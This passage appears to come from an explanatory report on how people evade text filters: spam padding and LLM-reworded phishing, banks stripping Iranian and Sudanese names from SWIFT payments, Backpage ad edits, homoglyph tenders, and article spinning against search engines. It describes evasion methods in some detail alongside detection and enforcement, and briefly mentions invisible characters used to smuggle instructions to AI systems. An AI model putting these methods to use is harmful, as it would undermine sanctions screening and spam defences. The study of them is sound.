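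User reports are an outside record, but they are incomplete because many people rarely report spam. When a new kind of spam arrives, most copies may go unreported. Taylor and colleagues warned that a filter could then learn to treat those copies as legitimate.

Sending patterns provide evidence even about a sender with no reputation yet. *Detecting Spammers with SNARE* (Hao, Syed and colleagues, 2009) tested a system that ignored message contents and instead used facts such as the time of day, the distance between sender and recipient, and the number of other mail senders at neighbouring network addresses. In logs from the security company McAfee, which covered about 25 million messages a day, the system detected about 70% of spam senders with a false positive rate below 0.3%. The researchers had to use McAfee's own scores to decide who was a spammer, so the test partly measures agreement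 with an existing system. Spammers can change these sending patterns by using hijacked computers, as many already did, but that takes more effort than changing words.

Reputation is useful only if spammers can't easily impersonate other senders. Providers use three authentication standards to prevent this. SPF checks whether the domain's owner has registered the server delivering the message. MAAWG, an industry group that fights email abuse, has noted that SPF can fail when someone forwards legitimate mail. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature from the sending domain. DMARC checks that the domain in the "From" line matches the one that passed SPF or DKIM.

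Authentication establishes where a message came from, and a spammer can pass this check by registering a domain and setting it up correctly. Spammers also moved to services with good reputations. Taylor and colleagues saw them open thousands of free email accounts and get other people, sometimes unwittingly, to solve the puzzles meant to stop automated sign-ups. eSecurity Planet's *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* describes a 2026 campaign that still relied on others' reputations, using hacked legitimate websites and domains resembling real companies' names.

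Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* describes the rules for anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These bulk senders must authenticate their mail and include a one-click way to unsubscribe from marketing messages. They should keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1%, and they lose access to help with delivery problems if it exceeds 0.3%. Google counts messages from all parts of a domain toward the 5,000, so a company doesn't avoid the rules by sending half of its mail from a subdomain. In November 2025, Google began rejecting more of the mail that breaks its rules.

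The authentication rules greatly reduced unauthenticated mail. Such mail to Gmail users fell by 75% after Google began requiring some form of authentication, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. After the bulk-sender rules took effect, it fell by 65%, or 265 billion messages in 2024, according to Google figures reported by tech360.tv. Some of the senders, honest and dishonest, began authenticating their mail, so these figures don't measure the reduction in spam.

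Google tells bulk senders exactly which authentication requirement they have failed, such as a missing signature, which helps them comply. But Taylor and colleagues wrote that Google kept spam scores out of message headers and did not sort users' spam folders by score, because spammers regularly test whether their messages get through. A score for a message's wording would mainly help spammers reword it.

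The law on commercial email also focuses on the sender. The US CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 prohibits false header information and deceptive subject lines, and requires senders to include a postal address and honour opt-out requests within 10 business days. It doesn't require advance consent, whereas European Union rules generally do for email to individuals. Google's rules give bulk senders only 48 hours to honour opt-outs.

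### Spam written by language models

By April 2025, language models appeared to be writing 51% of spam, but only 14% of emails that impersonate a colleague or business partner to obtain money, according to *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), published by the email security company Barracuda. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with Barracuda to analyse malicious and unsolicited emails sent from February 2022 to April 2025. They trained detectors to recognise machine-written text and measured the false positives on emails from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which people had almost certainly written.

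Barracuda had detected all of these emails. If machine-written spam evades filters more often than other spam, its share of all spam is higher than in this sample. Other estimates differ widely. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on machine-written phishing, cites a figure of 82% for phishing emails, which comes from KnowBe4, a company that sells security training. Phishing emails try to trick people into giving away passwords or money, so the two figures cover different kinds of mail.

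In the Barracuda data, the machine-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than those written by people, but they conveyed no more urgency. Some were reworded versions of the same message. Barracuda infers that spammers are testing which wording gets past filters and attracts more clicks. The variants fit that explanation, but spammers might also reword messages just so that a filter that recognises one copy can't block the rest.

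Rewriting a whole message can be far more effective at evading spam filters than swapping individual words. In one laboratory test, SpamAssassin let through up to 73.7% of the spam that a language model had rewritten, but at most 0.4% of the spam in which a program had replaced words using a dictionary. Evasion also depends on the filter. *Malla* (2024), a study of criminal services built on language models, found that phishing emails from the uncensored model Pygmalion-13B never got past OOPSpam, a commercial filter.

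Language models have also improved the filters. In late 2024, Google introduced a model trained on spam, phishing and malware that by itself blocked 20% more spam than before, according to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, classified 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and no false positives.

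That sample is too small to show that the model is safe for an email provider to use. Even if all 381 emails had been legitimate, a model that wrongly flags nearly 0.8% of legitimate emails would have flagged none of them about 5% of the time. At that error rate, a provider would lose nearly 8,000 of every million legitimate messages. Detectors can also look better than they are when their training and test emails come from the same collection. Many phishing detectors score almost perfectly on such tests but much worse on new machine-written emails.

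### The return of padding

Spammers are now padding messages with hidden, innocent text to confuse filters that use AI. Barracuda reports in *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) that it has detected more than a million phishing emails containing hidden text since April 2026. The recipient sees only the phishing message, while a filter that reads the underlying code also picks up the innocent text. The count includes only emails that Barracuda caught, so it shows how popular the technique is but not how often it succeeds.

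Hiding the padding keeps the message from looking strange to the recipient, but it gives the filter a new clue. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, which covers more than a year of data to July 2025, found that hidden content was far more common in spam and other malicious emails than in legitimate ones. So a filter can treat hidden text as a warning sign, as older filters did with "vi@gra". Barracuda recommends analysing what the recipient will see, which would exclude hidden padding from the score.

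It is often unclear which kind of filter a spammer is trying to evade. *"Comment stuffing" in an HTML phishing attachment* (Kopriva, 2026) describes an attachment that was about 97% padding, made from some 430,000 copies of the letter X. Kopriva suggests that the sender may have wanted to make the file too long for an AI filter to process, but calls this speculation. A security filter caught the message anyway, and the message had also failed DMARC.

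Microsoft (2026) found another form of disguise by accident while searching emails for invisible characters that can carry hidden instructions to AI systems. The number of matches rose sharply in February 2026, but the emails turned out to be financial phishing that used the characters to evade filters. Blocking every email that contains these characters would cause false positives, because the Welsh flag emoji uses them too.

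## Removing the words a search looks for in payments, listings and contract notices

In the 2000s, staff at several European banks removed Iranian, Sudanese and Cuban names from payment messages so that sanctions software in the United States would not find them. Unlike spammers, who have to work out what a filter reacts to, the bank staff already had a good idea, because the US government publishes its list of sanctioned parties and some of the filters belonged to their banks' New York branches.

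Investigators later obtained the banks' emails, memos and staff manuals. These are much better evidence of intent than the word counts in company filings, because the people who changed the messages often wrote down their reasons.

### How US banks screen dollar payments

When a company in Dubai pays one in Singapore in dollars, the money usually passes through a US bank. The banks send each other instructions over SWIFT, a messaging network with standard forms and numbered fields. The MT 103 form is for customer payments and names the payer and recipient. The MT 202 form is for transfers between banks. Field 52 identifies the bank that ordered the payment.

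US banks must follow sanctions rules administered by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), and most screen every payment with a filter. A bank must refuse a payment that breaks the rules, or freeze the money if a party to the payment is on OFAC's list, according to the *Commerzbank DPA* (2015). In that agreement with US prosecutors, the German bank Commerzbank admitted sanctions offences.

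A foreign bank could send a dollar payment in two ways. In a serial payment, one message went to every bank in the chain, so the US bank saw both customers' names. In a cover payment, the foreign bank sent the message naming the customers (the MT 103) directly to the recipient's bank, and a separate message (the MT 202) to the US bank that moved the money. Until 2009 the MT 202 did not have to name either customer, so the US bank's filter could have no customer names to check.

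Cover payments were a normal banking method. The Dubai branch of Standard Chartered, a London-based bank, used them for customers from all countries when it sent money in a currency other than the destination country's own, so a cover payment was not in itself a sign of concealment.

### A payment to Libya

In June 2003, while US sanctions against Libya were still in force, the British Foreign Office asked Standard Chartered to send dollars to the British embassy in Tripoli. The US Department of Justice's *Amended Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2019) describes what happened next, in a 2012 statement of facts that the bank accepts as true. Under such an agreement, prosecutors file criminal charges but hold off pursuing them while the company meets certain terms.

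An employee in London sent a payment as a single message, which showed that the money was going to Libya. The bank had recently told staff to use single messages because its New York branch could charge more for them. The branch's filter blocked the payment. The employee then resent it as a cover payment, without the Libyan details, and it went through. In an email to a manager, the employee called this "the correct payment method".

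The London staff wrongly believed the payment was lawful because it was for the British government. They could have waited for an investigation and a possible OFAC licence. Instead, they used the block as feedback on which version of the message would fail.

The incident alarmed managers in New York. In August 2003, the bank reported eight Libyan payments to OFAC, called them an "isolated case" and said that such cover payments were against its global instructions. It has since admitted that both statements were misleading. It had made 70 Libya-related cover payments since 2001, worth $12.1 million. In 2002, a senior manager in London had also told staff to keep certain payments to sanctioned countries out of the new single-message system, because New York would probably reject or freeze them.

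The bank kept sending cover payments to sanctioned countries after the letter. It had sent about 71 related to Sudan before the letter, worth $15.9 million, and it sent about 217 more afterwards, worth $79.3 million.

### Overwriting the name of the bank

Standard Chartered began handling dollar payments for Iran's central bank in 2001, and the central bank insisted that its name not appear in messages to New York. The London office's software copied the ordering bank's details into field 52, so staff typed over them with London's code. They later asked the central bank to enter London's code itself, and to leave out an abbreviation that resembled its own SWIFT code because it might prompt New York to reject the message.

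From 2001 to 2006, the central bank sent about 2,226 messages, worth $28.9 billion, that already contained London's code. Staff in London inserted the code in about 458 others, worth $2.3 billion.

Standard Chartered opened dollar accounts for five more Iranian banks in 2004. A senior lawyer at the bank objected to using its London office's code for them, because a US bank "would be getting false information". Staff instead typed a full stop in the field for the code. The lawyer regarded this as the same as leaving the field blank, but the written procedure warned that without the full stop, the Iranian bank's code might appear in the message to New York. Standard Chartered called this procedure "repair" and applied it to about 5,200 messages worth $79.5 billion.

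Commerzbank's software made a similar change automatically. According to OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* with the bank, until early 2003 the software replaced the code of every ordering bank, Iranian or not, with Commerzbank's own in outgoing MT 103 messages. Commerzbank reconfigured the software to stop this because a new German law was about to require accurate sender information. Managers then told staff to overwrite the Iranian names by hand.

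To do that, staff had to stop the messages before they left. An employee tested Commerzbank's Frankfurt systems and found that writing "non ref" in the field for the ordering party sent a message to manual review. The employee advised an Iranian bank to write this in all its future payments. Staff normally used this review to correct errors in messages, but now they also used it to find and remove references to Iran.

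Commerzbank's senior management told staff to stop overwriting in July 2004, nine months after the head of internal audit had raised concerns. The bank went on using cover payments, and it also avoided payment messages altogether by giving Iran's state-owned Bank Melli 500 cheques that showed an account number but no bank name. Bank Melli used 108 of them to make about $2 million in payments into the United States.

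Other banks did much the same. OFAC found that operators at the Swiss arm of BNP Paribas, a French bank, left sanctioned parties out of messages bound for the United States, on instructions from those parties or from BNP Paribas employees. The US Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Pleads Guilty* reports that in 2006, after US banks had blocked some Cuban payments, BNP Paribas removed the Cuban references and resubmitted the payments as a single lump sum. Combining the payments also made them harder to recognise from their amounts.

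### New names after each rejection

The Islamic Republic of Iran Shipping Lines (IRISL) was a large client of Commerzbank's Hamburg branch. In January 2005, the bank's New York branch rejected a series of payments linked to the company. A Hamburg manager concluded that "IRISL" was on New York's list of search terms, and proposed a "safe payments solution". IRISL owned many small companies, typically one per ship, and some of their names had no obvious connection with Iran. The Hamburg branch would route sensitive payments through accounts in those names. The manager proposed charging €20 for each of these payments, compared with €5 for an ordinary foreign payment.

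New York found some of the names, and the *Commerzbank DPA* records how the scheme changed in response.

| Date | What New York rejected | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| January 2005 | Payments linked to IRISL by name | Hamburg set up "safe" accounts for two subsidiaries, Lancelin and one the agreement calls Company 1 |
| January 2006 | A payment to Company 1 | Two weeks later, IRISL told its staff to use Lancelin's account instead |
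| April 2006 | A payment on behalf of Lancelin | In July, Hamburg moved the payments to two other subsidiaries |

Adding a name to the filter stopped payments under that name, but it also let the evaders know when to switch to another. Evasion should be slower and more expensive here than for a spammer, who can invent a misspelling in seconds, because a new name for payments requires a company and a bank account. This was a weak obstacle for IRISL because it already had the companies and Commerzbank was willing to open the accounts.

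Commerzbank's controls used the country code 616 to identify Iranian customers, and in 2007 the bank applied the code to IRISL companies registered elsewhere. According to OFAC, Hamburg staff then changed the codes to the countries of registration, so the companies no longer appeared to be Iranian. OFAC put IRISL on its sanctions list in September 2008. It counted 141 payments between then and January 2010 that appeared to involve a sanctioned party connected with IRISL.

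### The exemption for Iranian payments

Many of the hidden Iranian payments were legal under US federal sanctions law. Until November 10, 2008, a "U-turn" exemption allowed US banks to process a dollar payment for Iran if it began and ended at foreign banks that were not Iranian. Payments for Libya, Sudan and Burma had no such exemption.

This became the main dispute in the Standard Chartered case. In August 2012, the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Order Pursuant to Banking Law § 39* (2012) accused the bank of hiding about 60,000 Iranian payments worth at least $250 billion. Standard Chartered (2012) rejected the accusation the same day, saying that well over 99.9% of its Iranian transactions had complied with the exemption and that the rest totaled less than $14 million.

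The bank said it removed the names because US filters stopped lawful and unlawful Iranian payments alike, and staff would then have to review each one by hand while the customer waited. In Euromoney's *SWIFT*, Ed Shorrock of the law firm Baker & Partners described the bank as trying to avoid unnecessary blocks and a bureaucratic process. On this account, staff were rewording messages to avoid false positives, as someone might change a word to get a lawful comment past a moderation filter.

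The facts that both sides accepted in December 2012 support part of this defence. According to those facts, about $241.9 billion of the bank's Iranian payments fell within the exemption and $23.0 million were in violation, or roughly $1 in every $10,000. However, the violations totalled more than the bank had stated in August.

However, the defence applies only to Iran. The bank's cover payments related to Sudan came to about $95 million, four times the value of the Iranian violations, and the U-turn exemption covered none of them. The percentage also makes the concealment look less serious than it was, because the large volume of lawful business also hid the prohibited payments. A US bank had to confirm that a payment qualified for the exemption, which it could not do without knowing that the payment was Iranian.

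Standard Chartered argued internally that its London staff could do the checking instead, and they did screen outgoing messages against a list of sanctioned parties. The New York State Department of Financial Services alleged that these staff knew little about the exemption except that a payment "had to be offshore to offshore". The bank later admitted that 99 payments from London for Iranian banks, worth $7.4 million, had ended in the United States or had some other US connection.

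### What the banks paid and admitted

Standard Chartered settled with the New York regulator eight days after the accusation. *Statement from Benjamin M. Lawsky, Superintendent of Financial Services, Regarding Standard Chartered* (Lawsky, 2012) announced a civil penalty of $340 million and a monitor who would work inside the bank for at least two years. The two sides agreed that the conduct "involved transactions of at least $250 billion", which does not mean that $250 billion in payments broke federal sanctions.

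That September, the bank went further and admitted to intentionally removing or omitting information about Iranian parties, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order Under New York Banking Law §§ 39 and 44* (2019). The regulator acknowledged in the order that some of the payments might have been lawful, but held that the bank had broken New York law by hiding them from supervisors.

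Federal authorities settled with Standard Chartered in December 2012. The bank forfeited $227 million under its agreement with the Justice Department, and OFAC settled for $132 million over 911 payments worth about $133 million. The Federal Reserve Board (2012) imposed a $100 million penalty in a case that also covered the bank's incomplete answers to examiners.

Commerzbank agreed in 2015 to pay $1.45 billion, of which $718 million was for sanctions and the rest for failures to prevent money laundering, according to the law firm Steptoe. The US Department of Justice's *Commerzbank AG Admits Sanctions and Bank Secrecy Violations* reports that the bank admitted to prosecutors that it had moved $263 million for sanctioned Iranian and Sudanese entities. In its settlement with OFAC, however, the bank neither admitted nor denied the allegations, although Steptoe describes the payments listed there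 as admitted.

### How the practice came to light

Regulators had a good chance to find Standard Chartered's hidden payments in 2004. They had criticised the New York branch's controls against money laundering, and the bank agreed to work with the accounting firm Deloitte to review transactions from July 2002 to September 2004. The review reported none of the about $88.0 billion in Iranian payments that passed through the branch without Iranian details in that period.

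It used only the data held in New York, which no longer contained the names. The scoring system gave any payment that mentioned a sanctioned country the highest risk score, 5, and gave the bank's own branches a score of 0. Many of the Iranian payments appeared to come from the London or Dubai branch, so they received a 0.

Examiners also asked about cover payments and supplied search terms such as "cover" and "cvr". The London office's software marked these payments "CO", but the bank did not tell the examiners, so the search missed another $58.8 billion in cover payments.

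The reviewers found apparent Iranian payments by customers, with up to $172 million coming from Iran and $118 million going there. They warned that these might be errors, because a search for "Iran" also finds the name "Miranda". Their next report listed no Iranian alerts, which implied that the earlier matches had been false positives. The bank's overseas records showed $92.5 million in genuine Iranian customer payments in the same period.

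Standard Chartered began to abandon the practice because of a similar case at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. A review there, also ordered by regulators, found that foreign branches had been hiding sanctioned customers from the New York branch. Standard Chartered executives heard about this in 2005 and asked for legal advice. The bank stopped "repairing" messages in the spring of 2006. That September, an examiner asked how many Iranian U-turn payments the New York branch was processing. The total surprised the branch's own staff, and within weeks the bank decided to give up the business.

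Standard Chartered approached US authorities in January 2010, though the New York State Department of Financial Services alleged that law enforcement had contacted the bank a year earlier. The bank's consultants then examined more than 150 million payment messages and trade transactions, including the original SWIFT data. Unlike the 2004 review, this one could use records from outside New York that still connected payments to Iranian customers.

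Even with the names, the New York branch might not have caught everything. The regulator alleged that, as late as 2011, the branch's sanctions controls could not identify misspellings or variations of listed names, though spammers had been misspelling words to get past filters for years. According to Steptoe, compliance staff at Commerzbank's New York branch reported setting the thresholds in their monitoring software to avoid "too many alerts".

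### Concealment as evidence of intent

The federal crime in these cases requires a wilful violation of sanctions. An instruction to remove the customer's country from every message is hard to explain innocently, whereas a prohibited payment that slips through might be a mistake. The sanctions rules also forbid transactions meant to evade them. New York separately makes it a crime to cause a false entry in a company's records with intent to defraud, and altered payment messages put false information into the records of New York banks.

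In 2005, a senior manager in Standard Chartered's legal and compliance department wrote that the bank's "repair" procedure, read on its own, was "clearly a process designed to hide, deliberately, the Iranian connection". A memo that November warned that the procedure would probably lead to a heavier penalty if a prohibited payment came to light. The bank continued the procedure for several more months.

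The legal advice was less clear than those warnings suggest. In 2001, an outside law firm told the bank that it could remove the Iranian details as long as New York had another way to know that the payments were lawful. The bank never set one up. In 2003, a lawyer from the same firm advised full disclosure. A second firm found that New York needed to know the parties, but knew of no express rule requiring New York to pass their names to other US banks. A bank could therefore have believed in good faith that some payments needed less detail, but that belief does not explain why this bank removed the information without giving New York another way to check.

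In July 2003, a Commerzbank employee emailed colleagues about how to respond if New York asked why the bank's dollar business had grown so much. The employee told them not to mention Iranian banks under any circumstances, and ended the instruction with 13 exclamation marks.

### New message formats and their limits

SWIFT changed its rules in 2009 so that a cover payment for a customer had to include information about the payer and the recipient. The new form, the MT 202 COV, gives the US bank's filter names that it did not previously receive. Commerzbank's agreement with prosecutors requires the bank to keep using the form where SWIFT's guidelines call for it.

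After this change, a bank could no longer follow the rules for a message and still leave the customers out. But someone could still enter false information in the form, and even a customer's real name may not show any links to a sanctioned country.

From 2008 to 2014, Standard Chartered processed another $600 million in payments that broke US sanctions, mostly for clients in Iran, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services. Many of these clients sent instructions to the Dubai branch by fax or through online banking. One customer was a petrochemical company with an Iranian owner and an address in Dubai. Its payment messages gave its real name but did not mention Iran. OFAC counted 190 prohibited payments for this company between 2009 and 2012, worth $151 million.

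The bank had other evidence of where these customers were. Faxes from Iran often carried the country code +98, and online instructions came from Iranian internet addresses. The customers had not typed this information into the payment form, so rewording the form would not remove it. Another bank rejected one of the petrochemical company's payments in April 2010 after finding through its own research that the company was in Iran.

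Compliance staff proposed checking samples of faxes for +98, Iran's country code, but the bank dropped the idea after business staff complained about the work. It did not block faxes from Iran until May 2014, though doing so took less than a week. A later review found 11,809 faxed payment instructions from Iran, sent by 176 customers. In 2019, the bank agreed with the Justice Department to forfeit $240 million and pay a $480 million fine, less credits for payments to other authorities.

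A determined customer could hide these signals by routing faxes and internet traffic through another country. The signals were still useful for years because nobody was screening for them and customers had little reason to hide them.

### Edited advertisements and hidden tenders

Online platforms can also remove the words that would give a customer away. A 2017 US Senate report found that Backpage, a classified-advertising site, had published advertisements after deleting incriminating words from them. Such an edit makes an advertisement look cleaner but doesn't change what the advertiser is offering.

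Police who search the site for a deleted word will not find the advertisement. As in the bank cases, the company that was supposed to screen the text reworded it, so the advertiser didn't need to learn which words to avoid. The deletion also suggests that someone at the company understood what the word meant.

Look-alike letters in Russian procurement notices have hidden public tenders from keyword searches. The Cyrillic "а" and the Latin "a" look identical, but computers store them as different characters. If someone puts the Latin letter into a Russian word, a supplier who searches for the normal spelling may not find the notice. The tender is still public, but fewer companies are likely to compete for it.

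Unlike "vi@gra", this disguise is invisible to a human reader, but software can detect it easily. A search engine can treat look-alike letters as the same character, or an auditor can list every word that mixes the two alphabets. Ordinary Russian words don't mix them, so most false positives should come from things like product codes and brand names.

Changing letters doesn't help a buyer evade a check on a contract's value, but the buyer can split one purchase into several contracts, each below the value at which review starts. Each contract passes on its own, so to catch this, the check has to add up purchases from the same supplier over time.

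## Rewriting web pages to avoid search engine penalties

Most web publishers want search engines to find their pages and rank them above everyone else's. Search engines can't measure a page's usefulness directly, so they rely on proxies such as the words on the page and the links to it from other sites. A publisher can raise a page's score on those proxies without improving the page, and search engines penalise sites that do this.

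### How Google penalises a page

According to its spam policies, Google detects violations through automated systems and, where necessary, human review. The automated systems can lower a page's ranking without anyone looking at it. They include SpamBrain, an AI-based program that Google regularly upgrades to catch new kinds of spam, as Search Engine Land's *The new reality of Google’s spam enforcement* explains. A human reviewer can impose a penalty called a manual action, which may affect only part of a site or, in more serious cases, remove the site from the results.

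Google notifies a site's owner when it takes manual action against the site, and the owner can fix the problem and ask for reconsideration. After an automatic demotion, the owner usually has to work out what happened from the drop in traffic. But owners can get plenty of feedback by searching for a page and seeing where it ranks. Google's policies forbid automating these searches, which makes it harder to test thousands of versions of a page, but an owner can check a few by hand.

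### Repeated keywords and near-duplicate pages

The crudest method is keyword stuffing, in which a publisher repeats likely search terms until the text sounds unnatural. Google's example is a paragraph that repeats the phrase "app store credit". Other pages list every city where the publisher wants customers. Publishers add these terms to raise a page's search ranking, unlike spammers, who pad emails with innocent words to lower a spam score.

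A publisher can also spread search terms over many nearly identical pages. A plumber might create 50 pages that differ only in the town's name and all lead to the same booking form. Google calls these pages doorways and penalises them because they fill the search results with pages less useful than the one they lead to.

### Articles reworded by software

Copying someone else's article is cheaper than writing one, but search engines look for duplicates. A common technique is to break each text into overlapping runs of words, called shingles, and calculate

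similarity = shingles in both texts / shingles in either text

Software can defeat this comparison by swapping in synonyms, a practice called article spinning. Plagiarism Today's *A Brief History of Article Spinning* (2018) gives an example in which "The cat walked into the house" becomes "The feline strolled into the home". The two sentences share half their words but no run of four words, so their similarity is 0.

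*DSpin* (Zhang, Wang and Voelker, 2014) examined The Best Spinner, reportedly the most popular of these programs. It cost $77 and used a dictionary of about 750,000 synonyms. Its manual advised changing at least one word in four, because popular duplicate detectors compared runs of at least four words. Spammers could also get feedback by running the result through a plagiarism checker before posting it.

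The researchers used a spinning program to reword one article under various settings. The spun versions scored between 21% and 61% for shingles shared with the original, while unrelated articles scored 20%, so a detector could easily miss the more heavily spun ones. The researchers then compared only the words that the program never changed because its dictionary had no synonyms for them. These words made up about 6% of a typical page, but the spun versions scored 75% to 98% on this measure, while unrelated articles scored 28%. In a further test on 600 articles, the method matched every spun version to its source.

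The method also worked on real spam. Zhang and colleagues collected pages from 797 wikis that spammers had targeted. After removing exact duplicates, they found that 53% of the English pages were spun, compared with 7% on GoArticles, an article directory. They checked 396 of the matched articles by hand and found no unrelated pairs, although some were mostly plain copies. The 53% figure is weak evidence of how common spinning is on the wider web, because the researchers found the wikis through a seller of spam links.

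### How ranking updates changed what publishers wrote

Spammers posted these articles for their links, since a page tends to rank higher when many others link to it. They intended few people to read them, and some posted English articles on German and Japanese wikis. Clumsy prose hardly mattered because a spun article only had to pass as original, whereas an ointment seller who rewords a claim still has to persuade a buyer.

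The history of spinning shows how changes to a ranking program affect what publishers write. When links raised a page's rank, spammers could post one article, with its link, on hundreds of sites. Google's Panda (2011) and Penguin (2012) updates penalised duplicate and manipulated content, which made plain copies less valuable. Zhang and colleagues describe spinning as a direct response to duplicate detection. Spammers produced many versions of the same article because the ranking program now rewarded text that looked original, not because readers wanted more versions.

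The researchers expected their method to provoke a similar response. Makers of spinning software could change their dictionaries often or keep them on remote servers, where a detector couldn't copy them. A detector could then compare many spun articles to find which words stayed the same. This comparison would be harder with text from a language model, which can rewrite whole sentences without a fixed dictionary.

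Google sometimes updates its systems with little explanation. Its August 2026 spam update came with no blog post and no new categories of violation, according to *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (Rijo, 2026). After such an update, an honest publisher may struggle to find out why a page has dropped in search results.

### Enforcement against counterfeit sellers

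Wang, Der and colleagues (2014), in *Search + Seizure*, measured how well penalties worked against campaigns selling counterfeit luxury goods. At the time, seven of Google's ten results for "cheap louis vuitton" led to counterfeits. The campaigns mostly hacked other people's websites and used cloaking to show Google a page full of search terms while sending shoppers to a store.

From November 2013 to July 2014, the researchers ran 100 searches a day for each of 16 brands or types of product and checked the top 100 results. They recorded 2.8 million results that led to counterfeit stores, counting the same page again each day it appeared. These results came from about 27,000 doorway sites and led to 7,484 stores. They traced 58% of the results to 52 campaigns by comparing the code of the pages.

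The researchers estimated sales by starting 1,408 test orders at 290 stores and stopping at the payment page. The stores numbered their orders in sequence, so if one test order was number 500 and the next was 540, shoppers had started up to 39 orders in between. Some of those shoppers would have left without paying, so the method gives an upper limit on sales, but it can still show whether sales rose or fell.

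Orders fell when a campaign lost its place in the search results. The clearest case was a large campaign that Wang and colleagues called KEY. Most of its pages dropped out of the top 100 in December 2013, and Google labelled about half of the remaining ones as hacked. Orders slowed soon afterwards, and KEY's stores later stopped processing payments. The researchers couldn't tell whether Google had demoted the pages, the labels had put shoppers off, or the campaign had stopped promoting its pages.

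Partial demotion may not be enough to reduce orders. In March 2014, another campaign, MOONKIS, had almost no pages in the top 10 but hundreds in the top 100, and its orders held steady. The researchers concluded that Google would have to push such pages out of the top 100. However, they tracked only a sample of searches, and MOONKIS may have ranked higher in others. In the visitor logs of a counterfeit Chanel store, they found 174 doorway sites sending it shoppers, only 83 of which had appeared in their own searches.

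The warning labels did little. Google put "This site may be hacked" on just 2.5% of the results leading to counterfeit stores, and took 13 to 32 days on average to add it. It usually labelled only a site's home page, but hackers often used other pages instead. Even if Google had labelled every result leading to a counterfeit store on those sites, coverage would have stayed below 4%.

Brand owners could also get a court order to seize a store's domain name. Two firms carried out most of the seizures the researchers observed.

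| Firm acting for the brands | Stores seized | Average time in search results before seizure | Stores whose traffic moved to a new store | Average time to move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greer, Burns & Crain | 214 | 58–68 days | 130 (61%) | 7 days |
| SMGPA | 76 | 48–56 days | 57 (75%) | 15 days |

These 290 stores were only 3.9% of the total. When one store selling fake Abercrombie clothes in Britain was seized, its orders dropped at once, but within 24 hours the campaign was sending shoppers to a new address. Orders at the campaign's other stores didn't change. The Chanel store had moved to a new domain before brand owners seized the old one.

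A new domain cost sellers a few dollars, while seizing one could cost 50 to 100 times as much. Campaigns were at their most active for only 51 days on average, so a seizure after two months could easily come too late. Wang and colleagues recommended acting against whole campaigns instead of individual pages or stores. They also found that only three banks had processed the purchases they made from 12 campaigns. Pressure on those banks might work better, because a seller can replace a web page much more easily than a bank, but they didn't test this.

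These results are now more than a decade old. INTA's *A Look at Google’s Search Counterfeit Goods Policy* (2020) reports that in 2020 Google began removing pages that sell counterfeits when brand owners report them, and demoting sites that offend often. Because brand owners have to report specific pages, a seller who keeps changing domains may stay ahead of their reports.

### The rule on mass-produced pages

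In March 2024, Google introduced a rule against "scaled content abuse", which means generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than help users. The rule applies whether people, software or both produced the pages, according to Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024). The current version specifically covers copied pages altered with synonyms or translation. It also covers spreading pages over several sites to hide how many there are.

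Under this rule, a publisher gains nothing by making machine-written text look human, because what matters is a page's purpose and usefulness, whether a person or a language model wrote it. But Google's software has to estimate purpose and usefulness from proxies, which publishers can try to satisfy.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited by August 2026. The estimate is based on more than 5 million pages and corrected for errors in the detection software. The share was 27.5% on the sites with the weakest connections to the rest of the web and 11.6% on the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and WordPress.org. Links help pages rank, so AI text may be less common in search results than on the web overall, but the study didn't look at search results.

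In *DeGenTWeb* (2026), He, Govindan and their colleagues measured how many sites in search results were mostly machine-written, using Bing rather than Google. In 2025, they ran searches based on the titles of 10,000 wikiHow articles and collected the top 20 results for each. Of the 18,169 sites with enough text to classify, 13.6% were mostly machine-written. This is a lower limit because the detection software misses text from the newest models. The software wrongly flagged about 0.12% of sites from 2014, before such models existed.

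About two-thirds of the searches returned at least one mostly machine-written site. With 20 results per search, this would happen if only about 5% of results led to such sites and they were spread evenly. Neither study shows how much spam gets past search engines, since a machine-written page can be useful and comply with the rules.

### Renting a good site's reputation

Google generally presumes that a new page is about as good as the rest of its site. This helps a newspaper's latest article rank before anyone has linked to it, but it also lets the newspaper charge others to publish pages on its site. A casino promoter can pay to put a page on a respected medical site, where the same text will rank higher than it would on the promoter's own site. Email spammers similarly moved to free email services with good reputations.

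Google's site reputation policy, also announced in March 2024, prohibits publishing outside material on a site mainly to exploit that site's ranking. Google says it would probably allow a newspaper's coupon section, run with a specialist company, if the newspaper helped choose the coupons and took responsibility for them. It would probably penalise an unsigned article about CBD oil on a business publication's site if a marketplace selling the oil supplied the text and no menu linked to the article.

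Reviewers consider whether the page matches the design and quality of the rest of the site, who takes responsibility for it, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. A site could use its usual fonts on a rented page and name an editor who hasn't edited it. Google says that no single factor is decisive, so these changes are less likely to work.

Moving a penalised page doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) explains that moving the page to another established site may create a new violation there. Moving it within the same site may count as trying to get around the rule and lead to wider penalties. A new domain with no reputation is much safer, because the page has to rank on its own merits.

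### Publishers' complaints and the European inquiry

Google's manual actions under this policy reached many European sites in January 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To Europe* (2025). That April, the German media company ActMeraki complained that the policy was hurting its revenue. medianet's *Google ändert Spam-Richtlinien nach Druck der EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that other European publishers similarly argued that Google was systematically putting them at a disadvantage and reducing their advertising income.

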